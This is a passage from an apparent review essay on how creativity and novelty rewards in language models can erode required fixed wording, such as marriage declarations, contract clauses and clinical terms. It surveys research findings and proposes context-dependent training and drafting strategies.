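| +1.5 | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
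| +2 (towards creativity) | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

At full steering strength, one model lost about an eighth of its right answers, and its story score rose by about 12%. The other lost a quarter of its right answers, but its story score rose by only about 5%. At a strength of 1.5, both models' stories scored slightly below the unsteered ones, although accuracy had already dropped. So the lost accuracy doesn't look like a simple trade-off for creativity, and some of it may come from steering disrupting the model. Disruption can't be the whole explanation, however, because steering in the opposite direction made both models more accurate.

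In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues switched off parts of the models one at a time, a method called ablation. They replaced a component's output with its average, which removes whatever that component contributes to a particular text, and picked out the ten components in each model whose removal harmed creativity most. Removing some of these improved accuracy on trivia and on real search-engine questions, by clearly more than removing one of 200 random components typically did. With one of them removed, for example, Llama correctly named "narcolepsy" instead of "cataplexy" as the disorder that makes people suddenly fall asleep. The published results cover only the components that beat the random comparison, so they don't show that components important for creativity generally reduce factual accuracy.

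The researchers also derived a direction for wrong answers by comparing the model's activity when it answered correctly and incorrectly. They compared this direction with the creativity direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a check, they also compared the creativity direction with one for positive and negative film reviews, which should be unrelated. The similarity was −0.07 in Llama, as expected, but −0.46 in Qwen. Directions for seemingly unrelated things can evidently overlap a good deal in Qwen, which makes its 0.74 weaker evidence of a link between creativity and wrong answers.

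This is fairly good evidence that creativity and exact recall can conflict inside a small model, since the researchers intervened instead of only observing. It is weaker evidence about conventional documents. Steering changes the model in the same way whatever the user asks for, while a model in training sees prompts and can learn to be inventive with stories but exact with statutes. One-word trivia answers also leave no room for paraphrase, so the test can't detect whether a model that knows Article 1:67 perfectly could still reword it.

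### Changing the weights

Training changes a model's weights, so an experiment that also changes them is more relevant here. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six models (3 to 14 billion parameters) contrasting prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They identified the weights that mattered most for the first kind of prompt but not for the second, and made those weights larger.

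They then had 720 people rate the results of this method and of steering. On the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the altered models' ideas scored roughly 0.4 standard deviations higher on average for originality and surprise, but lower for usefulness. One of the best-rated ideas was to hollow out a book, glue in strips of wood and play it as a marimba.

We can probably infer little about contracts from the loss of usefulness. The test involves finding unusual uses for things like a book, and someone who asks for those has already given up some practicality. The unaltered models' more original ideas also tended to be rated less useful (the correlation was −0.49), so Schapiro and colleagues regard the loss as an expected by-product.

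More worryingly, their altered models scored an average of 3.13 percentage points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving unchanged any weight that was also important for a sample of MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed, yet scores fell by a further 0.71 points. They conclude that creative and factual abilities are entangled in the weights, though they acknowledge that their way of choosing weights may be responsible. For a developer, the failed fix matters more than the first drop in scores, because it suggests that protecting legal forms may take more than leaving certain weights unchanged.

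Comparing steering with changing a model's weights gives another reason for concern. Both methods raised scores about equally on a test that asks for lists of unrelated words, but only the gains from changing the weights carried over reliably to the Alternative Uses Test and a task of inventing game-show challenges. If training behaves similarly, a tendency towards originality learned on one task could spread to other tasks more than steering experiments suggest. However, these were all creative tasks, which are much more like one another than like conventional writing such as a lease.

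One of the six sets of creative prompts includes "Create the first verse of a wedding vow" and a request for a joke about electric vehicles. The non-creative prompts include a request to explain nuclear fission to a five-year-old. Most people would probably sort these prompts the same way. That classification suits the personal part of a vow, but a couple marrying in Australia also needs the legal part. A developer who collects training prompts by topic could easily classify the whole ceremony as creative writing and reward departures from convention in both parts.

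### A word game that rewards being understood

If creativity training always damaged precision, a model trained on a creative game should get worse at mathematics. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on a simplified version of the board game Codenames. One player sees which words on the board are targets and gives a one-word clue that links several of them, and the other player guesses which words the clue refers to. For instance, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage".

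The smallest model improved on all four reasoning tests, and the middle one improved on three. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the smallest went from 43% to 57%. The largest model fell from 80% to 67% on the same test, lost 2 points on a test of graduate-level science, and otherwise hardly changed. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the smallest model's gain and the largest model's loss were four problems each.

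The models that improved at reasoning did not consistently become more creative, which weakens this apparent evidence against a general loss of accuracy. When asked for lists of unrelated words, the smallest model used half as many different words after training as before. Only the largest model made fairly consistent creative gains, on 20 of 23 measures, and it was the one that lost some accuracy. The study is therefore compatible with a small general loss or none.

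Its reward also differs from a novelty score. A model giving clues earned points when another model picked the right words, so a clever clue earned nothing if the other model couldn't follow it. The game resembles Lewis's coordination problems more than a contest in originality. Developers might get more creative writing at less risk to conventional documents if they rewarded unusual text only when a reader can use it, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

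The largest model also got worse at one task with strict rules. In the New York Times puzzle Connections, the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. After training, the model fully solved 47% of the puzzles, compared with 51% before, and it broke the rule that a word can belong to only one group 17 times instead of 7. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the trained and untrained versions both solved 27%. Deshpande and colleagues blame overthinking, and suggest that the model may have neglected the rules because its training game had fewer of them. The effect is small, but neglecting a rule while looking for clever links is the kind of mistake to worry about in a contract. The researchers advise against using their models where factual accuracy is critical, such as in medical advice and legal reasoning.

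### Stock phrases in the wrong place

Even without special creativity training, models can choose wording that doesn't suit the occasion. Epanorthosis is a rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves, often to say something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) counted such corrections in short English texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and compared the counts with those in human writing of the same kind.

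In speeches, the models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the models used it less often than people did (1.3 versus 8.2). The rates differed little in encyclopedia entries and journalism. The excess in speeches came from the two larger models, while the smallest was close to the human rate.

The samples were small, with 17 passages of model oratory and 19 of human oratory. Boggia compared seven genres and acknowledges that neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The human speeches are also old, including some by Lincoln and Jefferson, so part of the difference may be due to when they were written.

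The counting method also produces many false hits, especially in human text. When annotators checked an Italian version of the detector, 82% of its hits in model text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text. If the English version is equally unreliable, the true rates for informal answers would be roughly 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people, leaving little gap, while the models' excess in speeches would grow. The finding about speeches is therefore more credible. It is also more relevant here, because commemorative addresses are a ceremonial form.

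Boggia thinks preference training is the main cause, because raters tend to like confident, emphatic answers. This is an inference, since the study did not compare models before and after that training. The phrase is a stock form from advertising that has spread to places where listeners expect something else. It turns up in every second speech, so it isn't novel, and a reward for novelty might even reduce its use.

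A larger study, *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), found a different mismatch in how often people and models use expressions of obligation such as "must", "should" and "have to". In 150 pairs of short stories written from the same prompts, people used them 25.7 times per 10,000 words and GPT-4o 7.6 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same prompts, used them 9.7 times. In a separate collection of personal advice, all eleven models used them much less often than people did.

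The shortfall depends on the word. These figures, again per 10,000 words, are averages over a collection of narrative non-fiction and one of questions and answers:

| Expression | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| can't | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| cannot | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The models' wording tends to sound official rather than personal. In a pair of stories about a mother who fears that her daughter is turning into a Disney princess, the human writer's character cries "I have to! I have to, for my own safety!", while GPT-4o's character says that they "really need to talk about these proposals". The difference also depends on genre. In persuasive student essays, GPT-4o almost never used "need to", while pupils used it often.

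Hart and colleagues attribute most of this to the formal text that models learn from, though they think later training may also contribute. If they are right, the pull is towards the conventions of edited prose. That would do little harm in a contract, where "must" and "cannot" are normal, but it could make a personal letter sound stiff and official. The researchers did not test professional legal or medical writing, so the pattern may be different there.

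### A liability clause that no lawyer would write

Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) built *ACORD*, a collection for testing how well software finds existing contract clauses. To explain why lawyers need such clauses, they printed a language model's attempt at a liability cap beside two highly rated clauses from real contracts. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other if something goes wrong.

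A lawyer corrected the model's version and explained the changes. The model's version began "Notwithstanding any provision to the contrary in this Agreement", which means the cap overrides everything else in the contract, but further down it listed exceptions to the cap, such as fraud and gross negligence. The opening would have overridden those exceptions, so the lawyer replaced that opening with "Except as set forth in" and a reference to the list.

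The model had also set the cap at the amount of the purchase price already paid. A buyer who had paid $10,000 of a $100,000 price when the goods failed could have recovered at most $10,000. The real clauses avoid this by referring to the agreed fee or to amounts "paid or payable".

Finally, the model added a paragraph calling the limits "fundamental elements of the basis of the bargain". The lawyer said that this is not common in commercial contracts and that its purpose is unclear. But similar wording appears in software licences and website terms, so the model may have copied a convention from the wrong kind of contract instead of inventing anything.

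The two serious faults in the example have little to do with originality, although the model may seem to have strayed from the expected form. "Notwithstanding any provision to the contrary" is a highly conventional legal phrase, but it was the wrong one for a clause with exceptions. Even the two real clauses share few words, since one comes from a racing sponsorship and the other from a reseller agreement. They are good because their parts fit together.

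Wang and colleagues offer this clause as an illustration, and one example can't show how often models make such mistakes. It is the only evidence here from a legal document, and it is better evidence of poor drafting than of a pull towards novelty.

### Rival explanations

A reward for novelty could lead a model to leave out or change an expected form, but three other causes could produce the same document.

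The simplest explanation is that the model hasn't learned the required form. This fits the liability clause well, since its author apparently didn't grasp how the opening words would affect the exceptions. It is less likely for the American president's oath, which appears in many texts, than for the Osage Nation's consumer disclaimer. Newer models have also learned much more law than older ones, so this explanation should account for fewer failures over time. It is easy to check, because a model that hasn't learned the form will fail even when the user asks only for the standard wording.

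The user's request is another possible cause. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, added an explicit request for creativity to prompts and left the models unchanged. Every model they tried then scored higher for creativity on stories. On computer programs, every model scored higher except QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, whose score fell. The score averages correctness with originality and surprise, so more of the programs may have failed to work even where the score rose.

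Boggia found that instructions can also reduce a stylistic habit. A single line telling Claude to avoid emphatic corrections cut them by 72% in Italian speeches. If one sentence in a prompt can change style this much, the Zwolle couple's wish for a relaxed ceremony could explain the missing declaration, assuming ChatGPT wrote the speech at all. But a request for a lighter tone can't explain why a model rewords a statute when the user has asked for the exact text.

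Ordinary preference training is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it can also teach a model to omit a declaration that its raters don't miss. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, all the models in the studies of rhetoric and obligation words had ordinary preference training. That training could explain why their writing fit the occasion poorly, without a special reward for novelty, but developers don't publish enough about their methods to exclude such a reward.

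An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same requests to three versions of one model. In this invented example, each version answers 100 plain requests for the Dutch marriage declaration and 100 requests for a light-hearted civil ceremony. Each number is the count of answers that contain a valid declaration.

| Version of the model | Plain request | Light-hearted ceremony |
|---|---|---|
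| Before preference training | 96 | 80 |
| After ordinary preference training | 97 | 62 |
| After further training that rewards novelty | 95 | 55 |

The last version leaves out the declaration in 45 light-hearted ceremonies. About 4 of these failures would come from missing knowledge, because the first version fails that often even on a plain request. The light-hearted request adds 16, ordinary preference training adds 18, and the reward for novelty adds 7. This subtraction assumes that the causes don't reinforce each other, though they may well do so. If they don't, a developer who removed the novelty reward would solve less than a sixth of the problem.

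If the last version had scored only 70 on plain requests, the novelty reward would be much more dangerous, because it would be changing wording that users specifically asked for. None of the rival explanations predicts such a drop between the second version and the third. The results on trivia and exams make some drop plausible, at least in small models, but don't show how large it would be.

Some of the models for this experiment already exist. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained on preferences, could fill the second row, and the version that Ismayilzada and colleagues trained from it could fill the third. That version also learned from examples of creative answers, so its score would reflect both the examples and the weights for novelty. Comparing it with their plain DPO version would isolate the effect of the weights. The first row would need an earlier version of the same model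 that can follow instructions but has had no preference training.

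## How a model can tell that the expected form matters

A model that can reproduce the Dutch marriage declaration perfectly may still leave it out of a light-hearted ceremony because nobody asked for it. To avoid this, the model has to infer from the request and the setting that some of the wording is required. Users rarely say so. They type the same "make this nicer" above a lease, a eulogy or a discharge letter, though each needs different changes.

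### Signals in the request

One sign that the expected form matters is that the text performs an act. Wills, oaths, resignations and notices to quit change something when somebody signs or speaks them, and they often contain verbs such as "appoint", "revoke" and "declare". But a novelist writing a wedding scene needs the same verbs, and the characters' vows bind nobody. (Austin set such cases aside, remarking that a performative is hollow when an actor speaks it on stage.) Missing a real act is more dangerous than mistaking a fictional one for real. A request for "a fun script for my friends' big day" contains no legal vocabulary, but if the user is officiating, the script may need to include wording that the law requires for a valid marriage.

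The expected form may also matter when someone has the power to reject the text, so a request that mentions a registrar, a court or a bishop deserves caution. But not everyone with that power wants standard wording. The jury of a poetry competition, for example, rejects poems mostly for sounding like other poems. The model therefore needs to know why the authority would reject a text. Even a court may accept many versions, as American case law on police warnings shows.

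Text that other people must match should usually stay as it is, such as a defined term in a contract, a category in a scan report or the line that cues a congregation's response. But the matching text is often missing from the prompt. A user who pastes in a single clause and asks for a smoother version may not mention that eleven other clauses use the same term. Sometimes the need to match comes later. A company's new slogan should be original, but once it is chosen, it has to be identical on every poster.

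Some wording matters only because a community treats it as given, such as a grace before meals. A language model can't reliably identify such wording by its high probability, because people often repeat phrases that nobody relies on. "In today's fast-paced world" is highly probable, but no community would miss it. Wording that a community does rely on can also be too rare for a model to have learned. A small congregation's prayer may appear in no training text, yet its members would notice a changed word at once.

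### Why the setting decides

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conventions, which rest on precedent, from norms, which also require a general practice of approving of people who follow them or disapproving of people who don't. A model deciding whether to keep a stock phrase can therefore usefully ask who would object if it disappeared.

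Norms can be explicit, meaning people can state them as rules, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A model can look up the Australian marriage vow in a statute, but not how cheerful a condolence note may be.

In their account, what counts as appropriate depends on the setting and is often arbitrary. They contrast an assistant that writes comedy with one that handles customer service, and point out that the same person will judge the same text differently in different places. Arbitrariness is a particular problem for a model that tries to reason its way to the right form. For example, a model could not work out that "probably benign" is category 3 by thinking about breast cancer.

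Leibo and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic. They argue that a language model already has the knowledge to tell a stray phone from a sweet wrapper, and that its user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Safety researchers once worried that a cleaning robot might throw away either one just as readily. Leibo and colleagues expect failures more like an actor forgetting which part to play. A missing marriage declaration could well be that sort of failure, since the model was asked to write as a funny friend and did so. It might do better if the user added that the friend is also the registrar.

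Some evidence suggests that briefly mentioning the setting changes what models do. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has better vibes. Each question came either with no context or between two lines that set the task as work on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and question, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Rewording the prompt had a much smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the least.

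Naming a writing task also sets its register and audience, but Trhlik and colleagues measured the models' preferences, not their wording. Their results show that models respond to the setting, but not whether they respond correctly. Without any context, all five models leaned further towards richer countries than they did on average, so a model that isn't told where its text will appear presumably still assumes some setting.

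Users who can't describe a setting can often supply an example, such as last year's letter. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, draw on a linguistic theory in which the typical features of a register serve a purpose in its situation. They had small Llama models analyse the register of an example before rewriting another text to match it. This preserved the text's meaning better than the other prompting methods they tried. They counted copying the example's content as a fault, which makes sense for most changes of style. But if a couple paste in the vows from a friend's wedding, those vows may contain the one sentence they most need to copy.

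### Sorting requests by task

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, propose that a model should identify the type of task before deciding how much its answers should vary. The researchers, from Meta and MIT, describe eight categories:

| Type of task | Example | What may differ between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
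| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Elements such as plot, tone or genre |
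| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

In this method, the model first assigns the prompt to a category and then receives an instruction that defines "different" for that category. For a mathematics problem, it means using several strategies to reach the only right answer. Earlier methods prompted for "diverse" or "different" responses regardless of the task.

To check the categories against people's judgement, Jain and colleagues recruited 22 people to mark 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different, and the other half saw a definition written for the relevant category. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the categories seem to capture distinctions people already make. When language models judged the pairs using the categories, their verdicts correlated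 with the first group's at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a standard measure of distance in meaning and 0.63 for a count of differing vocabulary.

The study used only 15 pairs per category and left out mathematics problems because the participants lacked the training. People also agreed less often about creative writing (74% of the time) than about questions with one right answer (99%).

The researchers then tested the method on 344 prompts, taking five responses to each. When asked generally for variety, models gave an average of about two different answers to questions that have only one. When given the instruction written for that category, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only one. On open-ended tasks, including creative writing, the method made all five models' responses more varied than the general request did. It reduced quality only slightly when graders used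 a checklist suited to each task. The commercial models put prompts in the right category about 85% of the time, but the two small open models did so only about half the time.

### Where wedding vows fit

Suppose a couple in Hobart, Australia, ask for wedding vows that sound like them. The obvious category is creative writing, whose instruction lists "tone, genre, point of view, theme, structure" among the things to vary. A model looking for a new structure might rewrite the vow as a question that the groom answers with "I do", which the Australian guidelines don't allow. The category for requests with one correct answer would preserve the legally required wording, but it would also give every couple the same vows.

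More accurate classification wouldn't solve this, because none of the eight categories covers operative wording. Jain and colleagues don't present their list as complete, and they suggest that a model may return to its default behaviour when a prompt fits none of the categories. A request for vows is unlikely to trigger that fallback, because it fits the creative writing category so well.

A deeper problem with using the user's perception as the standard is that an ordinary reader can miss the difference that matters most. The 22 participants would probably have marked "everyone here" and "family and friends" as "same", although only the first is acceptable in an Australian vow.

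The approach would work better if the model classified parts of a document separately. The legal wording in a vow resembles a question with one or a few correct answers, while the promises around it are creative writing. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could reason about the right kind of variety before it writes, partly to avoid variety that is culturally or socially inappropriate. That reasoning could also help it identify two tasks within one request.

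### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks of a model

OpenAI gives its models more general guidance in the Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants them to behave. It published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Another value, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection addresses how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

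KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec and now wants style to depend more on users' preferences. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 version, listed creativity alongside factual accuracy as one of the basic standards of competent work. The current version no longer has a separate section on curiosity.

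Some defaults are easier to override than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the latest revision, explained that hints in a conversation can override guidelines on tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), context can still override guidelines in this way in the new version.

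How a model handles fixed wording depends a lot on whether it treats that wording as style. If it does, a request for a relaxed ceremony can displace the marriage declaration as easily as the pirate persona displaces good manners. If it treats the declaration as part of the couple's intent to end the day married, a request for jokes shouldn't be enough to remove it. Faithfulness to intent and respect for professional norms both favour the second reading. But the model still has to notice that the ceremony needs a declaration, and it can't get that knowledge from a general value. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

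### Weighing the two mistakes

A model will often be unsure whether the expected form matters, so it has to compare the cost of undue variation with the cost of undue stiffness. Let $p$ be the chance that the form matters, $D$ the cost of departing from it wrongly, and $S$ the cost of keeping to it needlessly. Departing costs $pD$ on average, and keeping to the form costs $(1-p)S$. The model should therefore keep to the form when

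$$p > \frac{S}{S + D}$$

If wrongly departing from the expected form is 20 times as bad as needless stiffness, the model should keep to the form when the chance that it matters is above 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This threshold depends a good deal on how bad each mistake is. For the last line of a wedding toast, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. For a poem from the bride's sister, a stock text might be four times as bad as an unexpected one, so the model should write freely unless it is at least 80% sure that the form matters.

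The numbers in this rule, including $p$, are guesses. A larger weakness is that a low threshold makes the model give almost everyone the standard form. Suppose 1,000 couples ask for wedding vows without giving details, and 60 of them need the text to include a legal vow. That 6% is enough for the rule to favour the standard form, so the other 940 couples also get standard vows, which they could have found on a government website.

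Often, though, the model doesn't have to choose. It can include the legal sentence and write the rest freely. Couples who don't need the sentence then have to delete it, and might lose 0.1 each. Alternatively, the model can first ask whether the vows are for the legal ceremony, in which case everybody loses perhaps 0.2.

| What the model does | Cost to the 60 | Cost to the 940 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
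| Writes everything freely | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Keeps to the standard form throughout | 0 | 940 | 940 |
| Asks first | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Adds the legal sentence to free text | 0 | 94 | 94 |

On these numbers, the last option is by far the best. It also fits Mowshowitz's reading of the new version of the Model Spec, which is that a model should cover all its bases, if it can, when a request is ambiguous. The totals assume that the model gets the legal sentence right. If it gets one in ten wrong and nobody checks, six couples have a defective vow, which adds 120 to every row except the first. A short note telling the couple what to check is therefore worth including.

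### One fixed sentence and a free text around it

Suppose Priya and Tom, the couple in Hobart, want to make their guests laugh. A good draft for Priya might read:

> Tom, I promise to laugh at your puns at home and to deny knowing you in public. I promise to let you navigate, and to pack sandwiches for when we get lost. I call upon the persons here present to witness that I, Priya, take you, Tom, to be my lawful wedded husband.

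Below the draft, the model could add: "The last sentence is the vow from Australia's Marriage Act, with 'you' in place of 'thee'. You each need to say your own version aloud. I suggest showing the whole text to your celebrant, who also has to make a legal statement before the vows."

The note names the country so that the couple can catch a wrong assumption. A model can often guess the jurisdiction from a place name or a word like "celebrant", but the guess can be wrong, since a couple from Hobart might marry in Bali. The note also identifies the sentence they shouldn't edit later and the person who can tell them whether the text is acceptable.

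The jokes still mustn't contradict the vow, so a celebrant might reasonably object to "I take you for as long as the warranty lasts".

If the couple give no hint of where they are marrying, one line is probably enough: "If these vows are part of the legal ceremony, ask your officiant whether you have to say particular words." The same line would only be a nuisance under a wedding toast, and adding legal warnings to every festive text would make a model's writing stiff in another way.

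### Hard cases

A parody of a contract has many of the signs of a document that matters, but none of the consequences. Someone who wants an agreement between a cat and its owner still needs numbered clauses and a "hereinafter", because readers laugh only if they recognize the form. The model should keep closely to the register of a contract and put the originality into the terms, such as the cat's right to the warm half of the bed. The judgment is harder when the joke is partly serious. If four flatmates ask for a "Treaty of the Kitchen" with real amounts of rent and a line for each signature, the rent clause should be clear even if the rest is silly.

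When a congregation has reformed its liturgy, a model may mistakenly restore the old words. Once the congregation adopts a new blessing, that text is the expected form, but the old one may still be far more common in the model's training data, and so more probable. The model should ask for the congregation's current text, or at least mark the lines it has taken from an older one. Leibo and colleagues argue that one person acting alone can't change what is appropriate among strangers, but that deliberate collective action can. A single member's preferred version is only a proposal until the others accept it. Even their agreement isn't always enough, since a Catholic parish has no authority to revise the words of baptism.

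The expected form matters in a condolence note even though no wording is legally required. "I'm so sorry for your loss" is unoriginal, but the reader understands it at once and doesn't have to admire it. A striking metaphor about death draws attention to the writer. But a note made up entirely of stock phrases can seem cold from a close friend. Leibo and colleagues observe that what is appropriate between friends and relatives depends on their particular history. The model doesn't have that history, so it can write the conventional opening and then ask the user for one memory of the person who died, or leave a gap for it, but it should not invent one.

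Some users know the expected form and don't want it. If a couple explain that they are marrying at the town hall on Tuesday and want nothing legal in Saturday's ceremony, the model should leave out the legal declaration and not bring it up again. If someone wants a will in verse and seems unaware of the risk, the model can explain once that a court may have trouble interpreting it, offer a plain version to sign alongside a poem, and then do as the user decides. Similarly, in a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to help people reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".

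That deference makes most sense when the user bears the risk, as when a couple chooses to take a chance with their own ceremony. But a nurse who prefers the banned abbreviation "QD" to "daily" would be putting a patient at risk of a wrong dose, so the model should write "daily" and explain why.

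## Training a model to prefer the expected form where it matters

Suppose a developer scores each wedding text by its quality plus λ times its novelty, where λ is a number the developer chooses. A standard text with the legal declaration gets 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for novelty. A fresh text without the declaration gets 0.7 and 0.8. The fresh text wins when

$$0.7 + 0.8\lambda > 0.9 + 0.1\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \lambda > \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

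At a λ of 0.2, the standard text scores 0.92 and the fresh one 0.86, but at 0.5 the fresh one scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95. If the raters overlook the missing declaration and give both texts 0.9 for quality, the fresh one scores higher at any λ above zero.

The developer can therefore lower λ where the expected form matters, or make the quality score penalize omitting the declaration. Lowering λ is not enough by itself if nobody has noticed the omission, because even at λ = 0 both texts score 0.9, and training does not favor the one that includes the declaration.

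A third text might include the declaration among fresh jokes and score 0.9 for quality and 0.7 for novelty. If the raters notice omissions, the fresh text without the declaration beats the third text only when λ is above 2. But training can reward a text like the third only if the model sometimes writes one or someone supplies one as an example.

Researchers have tested most of the relevant methods on essays, slogans, mathematics and code. Using them for marriage declarations or contract clauses is still only a proposal.

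### Rewarding novelty only in some settings

CrPO and DivPO train for originality regardless of the prompt, while *Forty Shades of Blue* makes originality depend on an instruction. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, and the model is rewarded for answering differently in each role. Without a role number, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

The method also sets a minimum quality score for each prompt, based on a reward model's scores for five answers from the original model. A new answer earns credit for being different only if it reaches that minimum. The researchers compared this with adding a weighted diversity score to the quality score, and found that the results of adding them depended heavily on the weight. Diversity rose modestly at a weight of 1 and a lot at 10 and 100, but at the two higher weights, accuracy on general tests fell when the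 model answered in its numbered roles.

Without the role number, the model mostly kept its ordinary abilities. With step-by-step reasoning off, its average score on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. With reasoning on, the average rose by one point, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%, so leaving out the role number doesn't always undo the training's effects.

For a legal text, the switch is more useful than the gate, which rejects gibberish but could easily pass a charming ceremony with no declaration. The paper warns of varied but misleading answers in medicine and law, and suggests adding verification or retrieval.

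The developer still needs a way to decide when to use the switch. Suppose software estimates the chance that a ceremony has to be legally valid, then sets λ to an average of 0.1 for legal texts and 0.6 for creative ones, weighted by that chance. In the example above, the model then prefers the standard text only if the software is at least 63% sure that the ceremony is a legal one. If varying a legal text is 20 times as bad as using the standard text for a creative ceremony, the threshold should be far lower, at about 5%. The developer should therefore set λ according to how bad each mistake is, rather than by averaging.

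*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model against a range of possible rewards, rather than a single reward with a fixed bonus for diversity. It treats variety as a sensible response to not knowing what the user wants. If some couples want jokes and others want poetry, the model does better by offering both. But it gains nothing by varying the declaration in a town-hall ceremony if every plausible reward favours the standard one. The method therefore works for weddings only if the range of rewards reflects what the registrar wants as well.

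### Pairs whose better answer depends on the setting

Raters agree on which of two responses is better only about 65% of the time. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attribute this partly to prompts that leave out who is asking and why. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which of the same two responses is better. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the essay about vitamins and the history of the dish, while a student in a business competition should get the one about sales.

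The reward model is given a setting, a prompt and a response, and is trained to predict which response suits the setting. Each response is the correct choice in one comparison and the incorrect choice in another, so the model can't succeed by always choosing the more polished one. When the test included a short scenario describing the setting, the trained reward model chose correctly 96.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the model it started from. Without the scenario, both models were right about half the time. On a different dataset, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

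A developer could write similar pairs for the request "Write something funny for our wedding":

| Setting | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The registrar will use it at the town hall | Jokes with the declaration | Jokes alone |
| The couple married on Tuesday and this is for Saturday's party | Jokes alone | Jokes with the declaration |

The second row is as important as the first because, without it, the reward model could learn that a declaration improves any wedding text, and the language model would start adding legal vows to toasts.

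Pitis and colleagues used synthetic data, in English and limited to single exchanges. Reward models can also still ignore the setting. In one test, the researchers told the models they were looking for bad examples, so the usual preferences should have reversed. On a set of real chatbot conversations, their trained model still agreed with the usual preference 52% of the time, and the best model they tried did so 35% of the time.

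*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more careful check for reward models that infer a user's taste from earlier choices. The check keeps every text the same, reverses which ones the user preferred, and tests whether the model's prediction also reverses. If the model has learned only the topic of the texts, its prediction will stay the same.

Guessing the wrong setting can do more damage than judging the right one badly. Pitis and colleagues prove a limit on the total error:

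$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better one response is than another, a hat marks the reward model's estimate, $c$ is the true setting and $\hat c$ is the setting the model has inferred. Suppose the declaration makes a town-hall text 4 points better. The reward model estimates 3 when given the right setting, but −2 when it mistakes the text for a party speech. The total error is 6 points, of which 1 comes from the estimate for the right setting and 5 from using the wrong setting. Better estimates for town-hall ceremonies wouldn't help, because the model isn't using them. Asking the couple where they will read the text would remove 5 of the 6 points.

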